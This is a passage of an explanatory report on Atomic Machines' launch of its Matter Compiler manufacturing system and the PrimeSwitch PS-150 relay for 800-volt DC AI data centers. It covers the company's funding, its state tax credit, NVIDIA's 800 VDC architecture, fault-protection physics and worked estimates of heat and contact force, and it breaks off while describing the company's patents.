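# Atomic Machines, its Matter Compiler and its power switch for AI data centers

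## What did Atomic Machines announce, and who is paying for it?

Atomic Machines is a company in the San Francisco Bay Area that makes micro-machines, which have moving parts and features only thousandths of a millimeter in size. On 7 October 2026, after about six years without a public product, it introduced a manufacturing system called the Matter Compiler and the first device made with it, the PrimeSwitch PS-150. The company says the system builds different micro-machines from different computer code without new equipment for each design. The PS-150 is a small electrical switch for AI data centers that distribute power at 800 volts of direct current (800 VDC). At the same time, the company disclosed that it had raised $250 million to date.

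Almost everything public about the two products comes from Atomic Machines. The jobs site Simplify reproduces the full launch release in its company profile, *Atomic Machines*. Popa (2026) covered the launch for the technology site The Next Web in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, and attributed the technical statements to the company. The release included no outside test results, so the performance figures are company claims.

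According to those claims, the PS-150 opens in 50 microseconds (millionths of a second), about a thousand times faster than the large mechanical switches that power engineers normally use. It carries 150 amps continuously, in a package 9.5 millimeters across and 3 millimeters thick. Atomic Machines said it was already shipping the part to "early-access customers for evaluation". It did not name them or give a price, production volume or yield (the share of finished parts that work). It planned to show the part publicly for the first time a few days later, at the Open Compute Project Global Summit in San Jose from 12 to 15 October. The Open Compute Project is an industry body whose members share designs for data center hardware, so likely buyers of such a switch attend its summit.

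Some of the coverage dropped the words "for evaluation", which matter because an evaluation unit is a sample that an engineer tests before deciding whether to design it into a product. Three days after the launch, SignalRaise, a fundraising newsletter that Simplify reposts, wrote that the relay was shipping to data center customers, and advised other founders to have a shipping product in a customer's facility before they approach investors. But Atomic Machines did not say in its release what kind of companies the early customers are, whether they paid, or whether any had put the switch into a working power system.

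### Switches, contacts and very small parts

A relay is a switch in which an electrical signal moves metal contacts together or apart, so a weak signal can control a strong current. A contactor is a large relay built for high power. One example is Littelfuse's DCNEV150-MA, a contactor for electric vehicles with the same continuous rating as PrimeSwitch, 150 amps. Its contacts stay closed only while a coil draws power, but a control circuit cuts that power to very little once the contacts touch.

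The Littelfuse part also has a sealed chamber full of gas, and a magnetic field that helps break up the arc inside it. An arc is current that flows through hot ionized gas or metal vapor between separating contacts. It keeps the circuit live after the contacts part, and its heat damages them. Much of the bulk of an ordinary contactor is there to control the arc. Atomic Machines says PrimeSwitch doesn't need to do this in its intended circuit, because semiconductors beside it take over the current for the microseconds when the contacts open. The company also describes the PS-150 as bistable, meaning it stays open or closed without power.

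A closed switch still resists the current slightly, and this on-resistance makes it heat up in normal use. The heat is proportional to the resistance and to the square of the current, so doubling the current quadruples the heat. A resistance too small to notice in a lamp switch can become a cooling problem at 150 amps. Metal contacts have low on-resistance, and Atomic Machines gives a figure of 200 micro-ohms (millionths of an ohm) for the PS-150.

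Metal contacts have a second advantage, galvanic isolation, which means that they physically break the conducting path so no current can leak through. A transistor that is off can still pass a small current because solid material joins its two terminals. This difference is a serious safety concern for anyone about to work on an 800-volt circuit. The company's argument for PrimeSwitch is based on the trade-off between the two kinds of switch. Semiconductor switches are fast but heat up under a steady load and do not isolate, while mechanical switches isolate and run cool but take milliseconds to open. With PrimeSwitch, the company is trying to make a mechanical switch fast enough to work alongside semiconductor switches.

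Atomic Machines says no existing factory could have made PrimeSwitch, because its features are too small for conventional tools and chip plants can neither work with its materials nor assemble its moving parts. According to the release, casting, molding and machining reach their limits in the low tens of microns (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter, and a human hair is several dozen microns thick). For smaller features, manufacturers mostly use chip-industry tools. The resulting devices are called micro-electromechanical systems, or MEMS, and include the motion sensors in phones, the nozzles in inkjet printers and the tiny mirrors in some projectors.

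MEMS designers have to fit their devices to chipmaking tools, which are very good at laying down flat patterns in a few materials. *The Matter Compiler*, Atomic Machines' page on its system, calls each existing MEMS product "a feat of improvisation" and repeats an industry maxim, "one product, one process". A process that makes a good accelerometer is of little use for making a pump, so each new class of device takes years of process development. The company's release puts the number of commercially successful MEMS categories at about a dozen, a count that suits its case.

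Hard tooling is equipment made for one product, such as a mold or a mask, the patterned plate through which light prints a layer of a chip. A manufacturer pays for tooling before making the first part, and may have to pay again when the design changes. Atomic Machines claims that the Matter Compiler needs no hard tooling. In a thread on X the day after the launch, Holden (2026), the company's founder and chief executive, compared the system to a car factory that makes a couple of cars, then a laptop, then a bicycle. Holden said that a 3D printer, by contrast, changes only the shape of what it makes. So far the company has named one product from the system, a relay.

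Despite the company's name, the Matter Compiler as announced works with small pieces of ordinary material, not individual atoms. The company took the machine's name from *The Diamond Age*, a science fiction novel by Neal Stephenson, where devices called matter compilers build goods out of single atoms. Atomic Machines has long described atomically precise manufacturing as its distant goal, and its profile on Wellfound, a startup jobs site, online by November 2024, presents its current work as a first step toward it. Simplify's own summary goes further and credits the company with a "direct atom-by-atom construction path", but nothing in the launch release supports that. The release describes features "down to single-digit microns". Atoms in a solid metal are roughly a quarter of a nanometer apart, so a feature one micron wide is about 4,000 atoms across.

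### Jeff Holden and the years in stealth

Jeff Holden made his career in consumer software and logistics. According to *Jeff Holden*, a biography on the website of the aircraft developer Boom Supersonic, he earned two degrees in computer science at the University of Illinois and joined the investment firm D. E. Shaw in New York, where his first manager was Jeff Bezos. Five years later he followed Bezos to Amazon as its tenth engineer, where he led development of its supply chain and fulfillment technology. According to the launch release, he built Amazon Prime, the membership program, and rose to senior vice president. He later became a senior vice president at the discount site Groupon and then Uber's first chief product officer, where by the company's account he founded the divisions for self-driving cars, AI research and air taxis.

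Holden's experience in building large operations and hiring engineers for long projects helps to explain how a company with nothing on sale could raise so much money. It has less bearing on whether a relay the size of a shirt button can survive years at 800 volts, since none of these posts was in power electronics or microfabrication. Other people at Atomic Machines must supply that knowledge, and the release names none of them. The release may also leave out a founder. During the company's stealth years, Matthew Putman, the chief executive of the manufacturing technology company Nanotronics, interviewed Holden for a podcast. The episode's page, Utility + Function's *Jeff Holden*, introduces Holden as "CEO and Co-Founder", while the 2026 release calls him the founder.

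Job sites list the company's founding year as 2019, about a year before its six years in stealth began. According to the release, the company chose PrimeSwitch as its first product in about 2020 because it expected the power density of electrical systems to keep rising.

"Stealth" here meant that the company kept its product secret. It did not hide its existence, its general plan or its address. The local business directory Berkeley Startup Cluster's *Atomic Machines* placed it at 950 Gilman Street in Berkeley and described it as a developer of robotic manufacturing machines for a new class of MEMS devices. Its job advertisements told a good deal more:

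- In an advertisement online by May 2024, for a safety manager, Atomic Machines said it was creating a "smart digital MEMS factory" out of modular building blocks. It promised "text to device" manufacturing, in which a user specifies a device and the factory delivers a working one, and said that prototypes and volume production would run on the same hardware.
- By April 2025 Atomic Machines was looking for a vice president to set up product management, sales and marketing, and to lead the company out of stealth. The launch came about 18 months later.
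- In a later advertisement for a program manager, Atomic Machines used the name Matter Compiler with a trademark sign and called the system "fully autonomous and modular". It promised to unveil an "exciting first device" soon.

Readers could also have guessed at the device before the launch. *Atomic Machines*, a description on the careers site Gladeo, included "ultrafast high-power and high-frequency RF switching devices" among the machines the platform might make (RF stands for radio frequency). By February 2026, an online profile from the investment fund F4 Fund placed the first device in the AI data center market.

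These older texts show that Atomic Machines was promising a factory that turns a description into a working device at least two years before the launch. In 2024 the company called its plant a MEMS factory, but in 2026 it presents MEMS as a limited older technology that it means to leave behind. The Gladeo description also claims "commercial traction" for the first device. At the launch, the only commercial activity the company reported was shipping evaluation units; it reported no orders.

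The company now has offices in Emeryville and Santa Clara, both in the San Francisco Bay Area. The April 2025 advertisement listed Berkeley, next to Emeryville, as one of its two sites. Its headcount is uncertain. The jobs site Built In lists 129 employees and a Berkeley headquarters, which suggests that its profile is old. Simplify, another jobs site, lists 201 to 500 employees and 35 open positions, but also shows almost no growth in staff over two years. Jobs sites often estimate such numbers from people's online profiles, so these figures support only a rough estimate of between one hundred and a few hundred people.

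### The $250 million

Atomic Machines wrote that it "has raised $250 million to date", which includes every investment since its founding, but several outlets reported the sum as a new round. The newsletter SignalRaise counted it among four rounds "totaling over $500M" that had closed within days of one another, a total they reach only if the whole $250 million was raised that week. Spread over the company's six years in stealth, the money averages a little over $40 million a year, which is a lot for a company without a product on the market but modest for one building a new kind of factory.

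The release names nine investors. Eight are the investment firms Gigafund, Valor Equity Partners, Construct Capital, Tru Arrow Partners, Sozo Ventures, KAS Venture Partners, XTX Ventures and OneIM. The other is the Regents of the University of California, the board that governs the state's public university system and oversees its investments. The Regents hold a stake in the company, as the other investors do. The release puts the word "including" before the list, so there may be others. None of the nine is a chipmaker, a manufacturer of electrical equipment or a company known mainly as a data center operator. Such a company would have had its own engineers to examine the switch, so its investment would have given outsiders some evidence about the technology. The financial investors may have commissioned a similar examination, but they haven't published one.

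Gigafund is the only investor quoted in the release. Luke Nosek, its managing partner and an early PayPal executive, compared the Matter Compiler to "vibe coding", in which people describe software in plain language and AI writes it, and called the launch "the start of vibe manufacturing". Nosek was explaining an investment already made, and his statement predicts what the system will let people do.

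The company gave no valuation and did not break the total down by round, as Popa noted. By December 2025, Premier Alternatives, a site that offers shares in private companies, listed Atomic Machines as having raised $144.2 million and being worth $375 million. The site cites no source for either number, and the company has confirmed neither. If the first number were right, the company would have raised roughly $106 million in the ten months or so before the launch.

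Emerald AI, which writes software that eases the load of data centers on the electricity grid, raised $150 million in August 2026. That is less than the $250 million Atomic Machines has raised in total, but Emerald AI raised it in a single round and, as a software company, does not have to equip a factory. Among hardware companies outside the power business, the quantum computing company Universal Quantum raised over $100 million in the same week in October, and Mecka AI, which collects data on human movement to train robots, raised $60 million. Mecka AI's investors include Nvidia, Samsung and the venture arm of Qualcomm, while Atomic Machines lists no comparable industrial backers. The Atomic Machines total is large but not extraordinary next to these sums, though a fair comparison would need the size of its latest round, which the company has not disclosed.

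### California's tax credit

California has also promised Atomic Machines a $15 million tax credit. The credit comes from California Competes, a program for companies that expand in the state, run by the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz). The program's committee approved the agreement on 12 November 2025. GO-Biz's *California Competes Committee Meeting* (2025) shows that the agreement also includes a planned investment of $156.3 million and a net increase of 305 employees. The project covers Santa Clara, Emeryville and the "Greater East Bay Area", and the record lists the company's industry as micro-electromechanical systems manufacturing.

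Five days later, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom publicized the award in *Governor Newsom announces nearly $100M to accelerate California’s manufacturing industry* (2025), which listed Atomic Machines first among nine companies. The company officially left stealth eleven months later.

Atomic Machines plans to spend $156.3 million on the expansion. The public subsidy is $15 million, a little under ten cents for each dollar of planned spending, or about $49,000 for each new job. Simplify's line about California awarding "expansion support for $156.3 million" could be misread as giving the size of the subsidy. The company will presumably pay for the expansion from the $250 million it has raised in total from investors. The full $156.3 million would be more than 60 percent of that total, part of which the company must already have spent, so it may need further investment, loans or revenue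 to carry out the whole plan.

Atomic Machines planned to invest by far the most of the nine companies, about 42 percent of their combined total of roughly $370 million. Its credit was the second largest, after the $48.75 million for Hadrian Automation, an aerospace manufacturer that promised 650 jobs for a third of the investment.

The credit lowers the tax a company owes if the company meets certain conditions. *California doles out 100 million to improve jobs manufacturing in the state*, an article in the trade magazine IMPO, lists the usual terms: a company must hire full-time employees in the state, meet wage targets, invest in buildings and equipment, and keep the new jobs for at least three years. When the committee approved the Atomic Machines agreement, it also voted to take back credits from 17 other companies, which total about $92 million in the GO-Biz record. Moxion Power, a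 maker of battery storage systems in nearby Richmond, lost its entire $25 million credit after telling the state that it would not carry out its business as planned. Adding 305 employees would more than triple Atomic Machines' workforce if it has the 129 employees listed on Built In's profile, and would still be a large expansion by Simplify's estimate.

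## Why do 800-volt AI data centers need faster switches?

Atomic Machines built PrimeSwitch for a kind of data center that is only now coming into use. In most AI data centers today, the racks (the tall cabinets that hold the computers) receive alternating current (AC), and power supplies inside each rack convert it to direct current (DC) at 54 volts. In May 2025 the chip designer NVIDIA announced that it would instead deliver 800-volt DC to the rack, because its racks would soon need more power than a 54-volt system can practically carry.

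Racks need so much power because their chips have to sit close together. An AI model runs on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once, which exchange data over copper links. Copper carries such fast signals only a short way, so a more powerful system means more GPUs in the same cabinet. NVIDIA's October 2025 post *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* reports that when the company moved from its Hopper chips to the next generation, Blackwell, each GPU used 75 percent more power, but the rack's power density rose 3.4 times because NVIDIA had joined 72 GPUs into one system. Huntington and Tu's 2026 NVIDIA white paper, *800 VDC Architecture*, lists rack designs for up to 145, 330 and 570 kilowatts, followed by racks that approach 1 megawatt, roughly the average demand of 800 American homes.

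### Less current, less copper

Power is voltage times current, so a rack's current is its power divided by its voltage, or I = P/V. For a rack of 1 megawatt:

- at 54 volts, 1,000,000 ÷ 54 ≈ 18,500 amps
- at 800 volts, 1,000,000 ÷ 800 = 1,250 amps

Raising the voltage from 54 to 800 volts cuts the current needed for the same power by a factor of about 15. Because heat depends on the square of the current, the same copper bar would give off about 220 times less heat. In practice, designers use much of this gain to make the copper thinner. NVIDIA estimates that a 1-megawatt rack at 54 volts needs up to 200 kilograms of copper busbars, the solid bars that carry current through the rack. A 1-gigawatt data center would need up to 200 metric tons. The 54-volt power supplies would also leave no room in the rack for computers.

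The gain over the alternating current in the rest of the building is much smaller. A typical 415-volt AC supply has three live wires, which together deliver at most about 720 watts when each carries one amp, or 240 watts per wire. Two wires at 800 VDC deliver 800 watts per amp, or 400 per wire, about two-thirds more. NVIDIA claimed 85 percent more power through the same conductor in a May 2025 post and 157 percent more in October. It did not show how it calculated either figure, and may have counted the wires differently. The company also claims up to 5 percent better end-to-end efficiency, since every conversion between AC and DC wastes some power.

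Electric cars and solar farms already use direct current at such voltages. Ships have used 1,000-volt DC systems of up to 20 megawatts since 2013, according to *Redefining Power Infrastructure for AI*, a paper from ABB, which supplies this equipment. But in *Protections for Data Centers Powered by Direct Current*, a paper that Siemens published in December 2025, Yang and Tu warn that data centers tolerate brief dips in voltage less well. A ship's machinery has enough momentum to keep running through a dip, while a rack of computers stores so little energy that it can shut down.

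### From the grid to the chip

A large data center today might take power from the grid at 35,000 volts AC. A transformer lowers this to 415 volts, a battery-backed unit conditions it, and cables or overhead bars carry it to the racks. Power supplies in each rack convert it to 54 VDC, and more converters on each tray of computers lower the voltage again for the chips. In the layout NVIDIA is working toward, a large converter turns grid power directly into 800 VDC, which runs to the trays. There a single converter divides the voltage by 64, to about 12 volts. It sits right beside the GPU, so the very high current at 12 volts has only a short distance to travel.

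Huntington and Tu place switches at several points along the 800-volt part of this path. A feeder breaker, preferably rated at 1,250 amps, protects the overhead bars that run along a row of racks. Boxes called tap cans take power off the bars for individual racks, each through a 125-amp branch breaker. Both kinds of breaker must open automatically in a fault. Inside the rack, NVIDIA wants 125-amp solid-state breakers on the shelves that convert 800 volts to 54.

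There is also a contactor in the tap can. It closes only after a technician has locked the rack's plug in place, and it opens before the plug comes free, so nobody pulls out a live cable and draws an arc. A delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter here, because a person takes far longer to release a plug.

Hot-swap switches let a technician slide a computer tray into a running rack. The tray contains empty capacitors, which store charge and can take it in very quickly, so the switch fills them gradually to prevent a surge. In *Powering the Future of AI*, the chipmaker Analog Devices promised hot-swap devices for 800-volt racks. For longer repairs, a technician also needs a disconnect, a switch that leaves a physical gap in the circuit.

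A 125-amp branch at 800 volts carries 100 kilowatts, so a 330-kilowatt rack needs at least four. PrimeSwitch, at 150 amps, is about the right size for these branches but much too small for a 1,250-amp feeder.

### The rollout at the end of 2026

In 2025 NVIDIA expected full-scale production of 800-volt data centers to begin in 2027, together with its Kyber racks. By August 2026, in NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, it was describing a gradual change with three kinds of equipment. Huntington and Tu give the details:

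- The power rack is a cabinet beside the computer racks that turns the building's AC supply into 800 VDC for its neighbors. NVIDIA scheduled production for the third quarter of 2026. The 800-volt cables are short, and the first computer racks convert the power back to 54 volts inside.
- The row power center supplies up to 2 megawatts to a row of racks through overhead bars. NVIDIA expects the first ones in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest.
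- The DC power block supplies about 4.8 megawatts, enough for a large group of racks, and suits new buildings. A later version would convert medium-voltage grid power directly to 800 VDC using semiconductors, and NVIDIA expects the equipment for this toward 2029.

The tap cans and their branch breakers arrive with the row power center, so the largest market for fast 800-volt switches is at least several months away. NVIDIA's racks still use alternating current by default, and Huntington and Tu expect alternating and direct current to coexist for the foreseeable future.

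NVIDIA is developing the specifications with Google and Microsoft through the Open Compute Project. The three companies published a joint white paper in March 2026, and version 0.3 of a specification for the grid converters followed in July. NVIDIA says more than 80 companies are building equipment to these specifications. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* names ABB, Eaton, Schneider Electric and Vertiv among them. Atomic Machines, which was still in stealth in 2025, was not on the supplier lists NVIDIA published that year. According to Converge Digest, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn plans to install the 800-volt system at an AI center in Kaohsiung, Taiwan.

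The industry has not settled on one way to wire the racks. According to Flex's *Megawatt racks are coming* (2026), NVIDIA uses a single 800-volt line, while the Open Compute Project's Mount Diablo specification has one line at plus 400 volts and another at minus 400. Under Mount Diablo, a breaker may still face the full 800 volts if a fault joins the two lines.

### What happens in a short circuit

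A short circuit begins when something joins the two conductors before the current reaches the computers. A dropped tool can do it, or failed insulation. The computers no longer limit the current, and in the first instant the main thing that does is the inductance of the wiring. Inductance is a conductor's opposition to any change in its current, which comes from the magnetic field around it. It does not stop the current from rising, but it sets the speed:

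rate of rise = V/L

where V is the voltage and L the inductance. Suppose the circuit has an inductance of 10 microhenries, roughly that of ten to twenty meters of paired cable. Then 800 volts makes the current rise by 80 amps every microsecond. After 50 microseconds it has risen by 4,000 amps, which is 32 times the rating of a 125-amp branch.

This calculation ignores resistance and assumes that the source stays at 800 volts however much current it delivers. Both simplifications are reasonable for the first 50 microseconds. Later, resistance and the source's falling voltage slow the rise in current. Much of the early current comes from capacitors. A 10-millifarad capacitor, a size that Yang and Tu use in their examples, would drive almost the same 4,000 amps through 10 microhenries after 50 microseconds. Without resistance, the current would peak at about 25,000 amps after half a millisecond.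 The converter that feeds the network can limit its own output or shut down, but it can't stop the capacitors from discharging.

AI racks need these capacitors near the GPUs to smooth out swings in power. Thousands of GPUs work in step during training, and according to NVIDIA, a rack can go from about 30 percent of its full power to 100 percent and back within milliseconds. When a short circuit occurs in one rack, the capacitors of healthy racks on the same bars can also discharge into the short circuit, unless diodes or a fast breaker prevent this.

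Yang and Tu simulated such a fault in a 1-megawatt network with four equal loads. With a fuse on the faulty branch, the current rose for about a millisecond before the fuse melted. The other three loads discharged their capacitors into the fault, and their voltage took about 20 milliseconds in all to recover. With a solid-state breaker that reacted 3 microseconds after the current passed twice its normal level, the current peaked below 800 amps and the voltage at the healthy loads moved by about 1 volt. The simulation favored the fuse by leaving out the time a real fuse spends arcing after it melts. However, one of them works for Siemens, which sells solid-state breakers, and the other for NVIDIA.

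A breaker that acts this early also helps limit the outage. Ideally, only the breaker nearest the fault opens, so only one branch loses power. If the current climbs high enough before that breaker opens, the one upstream may open as well and shut down the whole row.

### Why a direct-current arc persists

An arc forms between separating contacts because the last points where they touch melt and vaporize. Alternating current falls to zero each time it reverses, which happens 120 times a second on the American grid. Each time, the arc loses its source of heat, and it doesn't restart if the contacts are far enough apart.

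Direct current has no zero crossing at which an arc could go out by itself (ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS, *Wenn Elementarrelais und Leistungselektronik gemeinsam schalten*, 2026). A mechanical switch therefore has to force the current to zero by stretching and cooling the arc until sustaining it takes more voltage than the supply can provide. At 800 volts, this requires a wide gap or a special chamber, often with magnets that push the arc into the chamber.

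A mechanical breaker can take longer to interrupt a small current than a large one. The current produces part of the magnetic field that pushes the arc into the chamber, so the field is weaker at low currents. Yang and Tu measured a 2,000-amp breaker and found that its arcing time was longer at lower currents. Mechanical breakers can therefore be slow in mild faults as well as severe ones.

An arc can also start without a switch, for example across a loose connector. The computers are still in the circuit, so the current stays near its normal level and doesn't trip an ordinary breaker. Huntington and Tu say that such faults need separate sensors that detect heat or electrical noise. A faster switch can't stop this kind of arc until a sensor detects it.

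### What fuses, contactors and semiconductors each lack

Fuses are cheap, and some are fast in a severe short circuit. But a fuse works only once, its response is fixed at the factory, and it can take minutes to melt in a moderate overload. If a circuit has a fuse in each conductor, one may melt before the other and leave part of the equipment live, so a technician still needs a separate disconnect.

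Contactors and mechanical breakers can open both conductors together, but they are slow because they have to move heavy contacts and then put out the arc. The fault current may still be rising while they do this.

Semiconductors have no contacts to move, so solid-state breakers interrupt a fault in less than half a millisecond, whatever the size of the current. But they constantly generate heat and need extra cooling. Their leakage current can reach tens of milliamps, according to Yang and Tu, which is enough to keep downstream capacitors charged, so a complete solid-state breaker also includes a mechanical gap. Hybrid breakers avoid most of the heat by carrying the normal current through metal contacts, but existing ones take 1 to 3 milliseconds because their semiconductors can't interrupt the current until the contacts open. PrimeSwitch is meant to shorten that delay.

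### How fast does protection have to be?

Atomic Machines' case for PrimeSwitch depends on ordinary mechanical protection being too slow for 800 VDC. According to Popa, the company compares its switch with a conventional contactor, which by its figures would take about 50 milliseconds to open. But breakers, which normally clear short circuits, are faster. According to Huntington and Tu, a 125-amp mechanical breaker takes up to about 20 milliseconds to clear one.

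NVIDIA plans to use these mechanical breakers despite their delay. Huntington and Tu expect them to be the main branch protection in the first production systems because they are easy to buy and engineers know them well. The operator has to compensate for the delay by giving each rack a second supply or enough stored energy to ride through the fault, which adds cost. Huntington and Tu expect solid-state breakers to replace mechanical ones as racks become denser and prices fall.

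Yang and Tu estimate that if clearing a fault takes 10 milliseconds, a 1-megawatt load needs capacitors of about 80 millifarads to keep its voltage within 10 percent of normal. This looks optimistic because it requires the voltage to start 10 percent above 800 volts and end 10 percent below. A capacitor that starts at 800 volts would have to be about twice as large. With faster protection, the load needs only about 10 millifarads, enough to smooth its normal swings.

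The same calculation sets a limit on how much speed helps. Those 10 millifarads can support the load for about half a millisecond, and Yang and Tu conclude that anything faster is "not necessarily beneficial" in a design with diodes that stop the capacitors from emptying into the fault. Without the diodes, speed matters more. Yang and Tu compared several devices in a capacitor discharge where the current rose at 200 amps per microsecond, which at 800 volts implies an inductance of only 4 microhenries. Only the solid-state breaker reacted fast enough. The hybrid breaker's result was an estimate, while the others came from tests.

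The strictest time limit comes from UL 943C, a document on ground-fault protection from the US product safety organization UL. In a ground fault, current escapes to earth, possibly through someone's body. Yang and Tu report that one class of device in UL 943C must interrupt such a fault within about 300 microseconds at 800 VDC, and they say that no ground-fault interrupter on the market can do this. A second class relies on thick grounding wires instead of speed, but these are hard to fit into a crowded rack. A data center can also connect its 800-volt system to earth through a high resistance, or not at all, so that a first ground fault passes very little current and the protection has more time to act. StorageReview lists high-resistance grounding among the mandatory protections, while Huntington and Tu treat the choice of grounding as still open.

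Faster switching also reduces the danger of an arc flash, the burst of heat and hot gas from an arc in the open. The energy released depends on the current and on how long it lasts. Yang and Tu argue that the arc has not fully formed if protection acts within a millisecond, but they add that earlier studies have hardly examined such short times.

Few engineers without a commercial interest have published on how fast protection for 800-volt racks needs to be. *SiC-Schalter sollen Kurzschlüsse in Mikrosekunden stoppen* (Richter, 2026) describes a semiconductor breaker meant to cut off a fault within a few microseconds, which shows what suppliers are aiming for. *Medium-Voltage Circuit Breaker Unlocks Electricity Abundance, Savings* (Energy Central) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built breakers that interrupt DC faults in under 50 microseconds.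 They tested the breakers at up to 1,800 volts and are working toward 10,000, though the work is more for power grids than for racks. *Vendor-Independent Protection Framework Conceived for 800-V DC Systems* (Electronic Design, 2026) reports that in November 2026 SolarEdge and NVIDIA were still setting out what evidence should be required for 800-volt protection.

Atomic Machines claims that PrimeSwitch opens in 50 microseconds, which would fit easily within UL's 300 microseconds and leave time to detect the fault and stop the current. That speed would help less if a nearby capacitor fed the fault. At 200 amps per microsecond, the current would rise by 10,000 amps while the contacts were opening, and the semiconductors beside them would have to withstand it.

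## What do PrimeSwitch's published figures mean?

Holden (2026) gave the main figures for the PS-150 in the launch thread on X:

- on-resistance: 200 micro-ohms
- continuous current: 150 amps
- opening time: 50 microseconds
- isolation when open: 1,500 volts
- power needed to stay open or closed: none
- package: hermetic (airtight), 9.5 by 3 millimeters

All six figures are company claims. Textbook physics can show what a switch must do to meet them, and some are hard to achieve together. The contacts must press together firmly to keep resistance low, but the switch is faster if its parts are light and come apart easily. A wide gap gives good isolation but takes longer to cross. Holden's thread doesn't give the gap, the contact force or the gas inside the package, so calculations below that need these values use assumed ones.

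### Heat at 150 amps

At full load, the PS-150 would give off 150² × 0.0002 = 4.5 watts of heat (the square of the current times the resistance) from a very small device. The voltage across it would be 150 × 0.0002 = 0.03 volts, or 30 millivolts. A circuit carrying 150 amps at 800 volts delivers 120 kilowatts, so the relay would waste about one watt in 27,000.

Judging by its two dimensions, the package appears to be round. Its face would have an area of about 0.7 square centimeters and give off about 6 watts of heat per square centimeter (5 if the package is square). An AI processor gives off roughly ten times as much heat from the same area, but it sits under a large heat sink or a liquid-cooled plate.

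The air around the package could not cool the relay by itself. Still air removes roughly 10 watts per square meter of surface for each degree Celsius of temperature difference. The package has a surface area of about 2.3 square centimeters, so it would have to be nearly 2,000 degrees hotter than the air to lose 4.5 watts. Most of the heat therefore has to leave through the terminals or through a cooled plate against the package.

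Removing the relay's 4.5 watts of heat is not especially difficult. A copper plate the size of a playing card, with air on both sides, could do it while staying about 40 degrees above the surrounding air. But the copper carrying the current also heats up. A cable with a cross-section of 50 square millimeters, a plausible size for 150 amps, gives off almost 8 watts per meter, so the relay would add as much heat as about 60 centimeters of this cable. Engineers using the PS-150 will have to plan the copper around it as part of its cooling, and a thin track on a circuit board would not be enough.

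The heat may also exceed 4.5 watts, because copper's resistance rises by about 30 percent between 20 and 100 degrees Celsius. If the company measured 200 micro-ohms at room temperature, a hot relay could give off nearly 6 watts. Holden doesn't give the temperature, or say whether 200 micro-ohms is a typical value or a guaranteed maximum. Contactor makers often publish a maximum. For a 60-amp, 450-volt contactor, Panasonic's *EV Series Relays (DC Contactors)* lists a maximum of 67 millivolts across the contacts at 20 amps. That is about 3.4 milliohms, or 17 times the PrimeSwitch figure, though a typical unit's resistance may be lower.

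### A feed of one megawatt

A one-megawatt feed carries 1,250 amps and would need nine PS-150s in parallel. If they shared the current equally, each would carry 139 amps, and together they would give off about 35 watts of heat. Nine would leave no real margin, because if one relay failed to close, the other eight would each carry 156 amps, which is above their rating.

Equal sharing is also hard to achieve when the resistances are so low, because a slightly better joint at one relay is enough to upset the balance. Current divides in inverse proportion to resistance, so if one of the nine paths had 10 percent less resistance than the others, its relay would carry about 152 amps. Heating corrects this a little, because the relay carrying more current gets hotter and its resistance rises. If the relays didn't open at the same moment, the last one would briefly carry the whole current unless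 semiconductors in parallel with them had already taken it over. A designer would probably use ten or more relays for such a feed, or a larger device.

### How hard do the contacts have to press?

Two pieces of metal that look flat touch only at a few high points. All the current has to squeeze through these small spots, and this adds resistance. Ragnar Holm, a Swedish engineer who did much to found the study of electrical contacts, worked out how the resistance depends on the force. For a single round spot of radius *a* between two pieces of the same metal, the resistance is

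R = ρ/(2a)

where ρ is the metal's resistivity. The spot grows under pressure until it can bear the load, so the force is its area times the hardness of the metal, or F = Hπa². Together the two formulas give the force for a chosen resistance:

F = πHρ²/(4R²)

For copper, ρ is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-meters, and 1 gigapascal is a reasonable hardness. A contact of 200 micro-ohms then needs a force of 5.7 newtons, roughly the weight of 600 grams. The spot would be about 85 microns across. These figures are for perfectly clean copper with all 200 micro-ohms in the contact. Some of the resistance must lie in the terminals and other metal parts, so the contact's resistance has to be below 200 micro-ohms. Halving it takes four times the force.

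Most MEMS switches use electrostatic actuators, which pull two charged surfaces together, typically with a force between a few micronewtons and a few millinewtons. Relays with hard contact metals such as ruthenium need about 5 to 10 millinewtons to reach a resistance that is low by MEMS standards. The copper contact in this example needs roughly 600 to 1,100 times as much force as those relays.

Designers can reduce the force by dividing the current among many small contacts. If *n* equal contacts share the current, each can have *n* times the resistance. Each then needs only 1/n² of the original force, and together they need 1/n.

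| Number of copper contacts | Force on each | Total force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 N | 5.7 N |
| 10 | 57 mN | 570 mN |
| 100 | 0.57 mN | 57 mN |
| 240 | 0.1 mN | 24 mN |

The gain stops at around 100 to 240 contacts. A MEMS contact needs at least 0.1 to 0.6 millinewtons of force to conduct reliably, since a weaker force may not break through the thin films on the metal. The contacts also have to press equally hard, or a few of them will carry most of the current.

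The American company Menlo Micro already sells a switch that combines many small contacts. According to TechInsights' *Menlo Micro Delivers World’s Highest Power MEMS Switch*, its MM9200 has more than 400 switches in one package and an on-resistance of 10 milliohms. Menlo Micro describes an array of this size as a 10-amp device. It would take 50 of these packages in parallel to reach 200 micro-ohms, so the PS-150 needs much more than a single array like the MM9200's.

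Contact force matters even more during a short circuit. In the earlier example of an 800-volt fault, the current rose by 4,000 amps in 50 microseconds. At that current, a resistance of 200 micro-ohms would put 0.8 volts across the contacts. Copper contacts start to soften at about 0.12 volts and melt at about 0.43, which this resistance would produce at 600 and 2,150 amps. A contact spot 85 microns across heats up within tens of microseconds, so it could melt before the relay finished opening. These current limits would be higher if much of the 200 micro-ohms lay elsewhere in the relay.

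The current also tends to push the contacts apart, because it flows inward toward the spot on one side and outward on the other. For a contact 2 millimeters wide, this force is about 7 millinewtons at 150 amps but about 5 newtons at 4,000 amps, nearly as much as the force that holds the single copper contact closed. Using more contacts doesn't remove the problem, because the repulsion and the required closing force fall in about the same proportion. In a fault, the current therefore has to move to the semiconductors before it damages the contacts or forces them open.

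### What the patents disclose

Atomic Machines' patents describe two ways to get low resistance without a very large force. IPqwery's list of the company's patents and trademarks, *Atomic Machines, Inc*, includes at least five inventions that concern relays or breakers. The company filed for all of them in the United States between April and June 2024.

One patent, granted in the US in April 2025, covers a contact with many small conductive flexures, which are springy fingers that stand up from a base. Each finger bends separately, so all of them touch the opposite surface despite its high and low points, and the base never reaches even the highest points. This is a way to make many parallel contacts press evenly.

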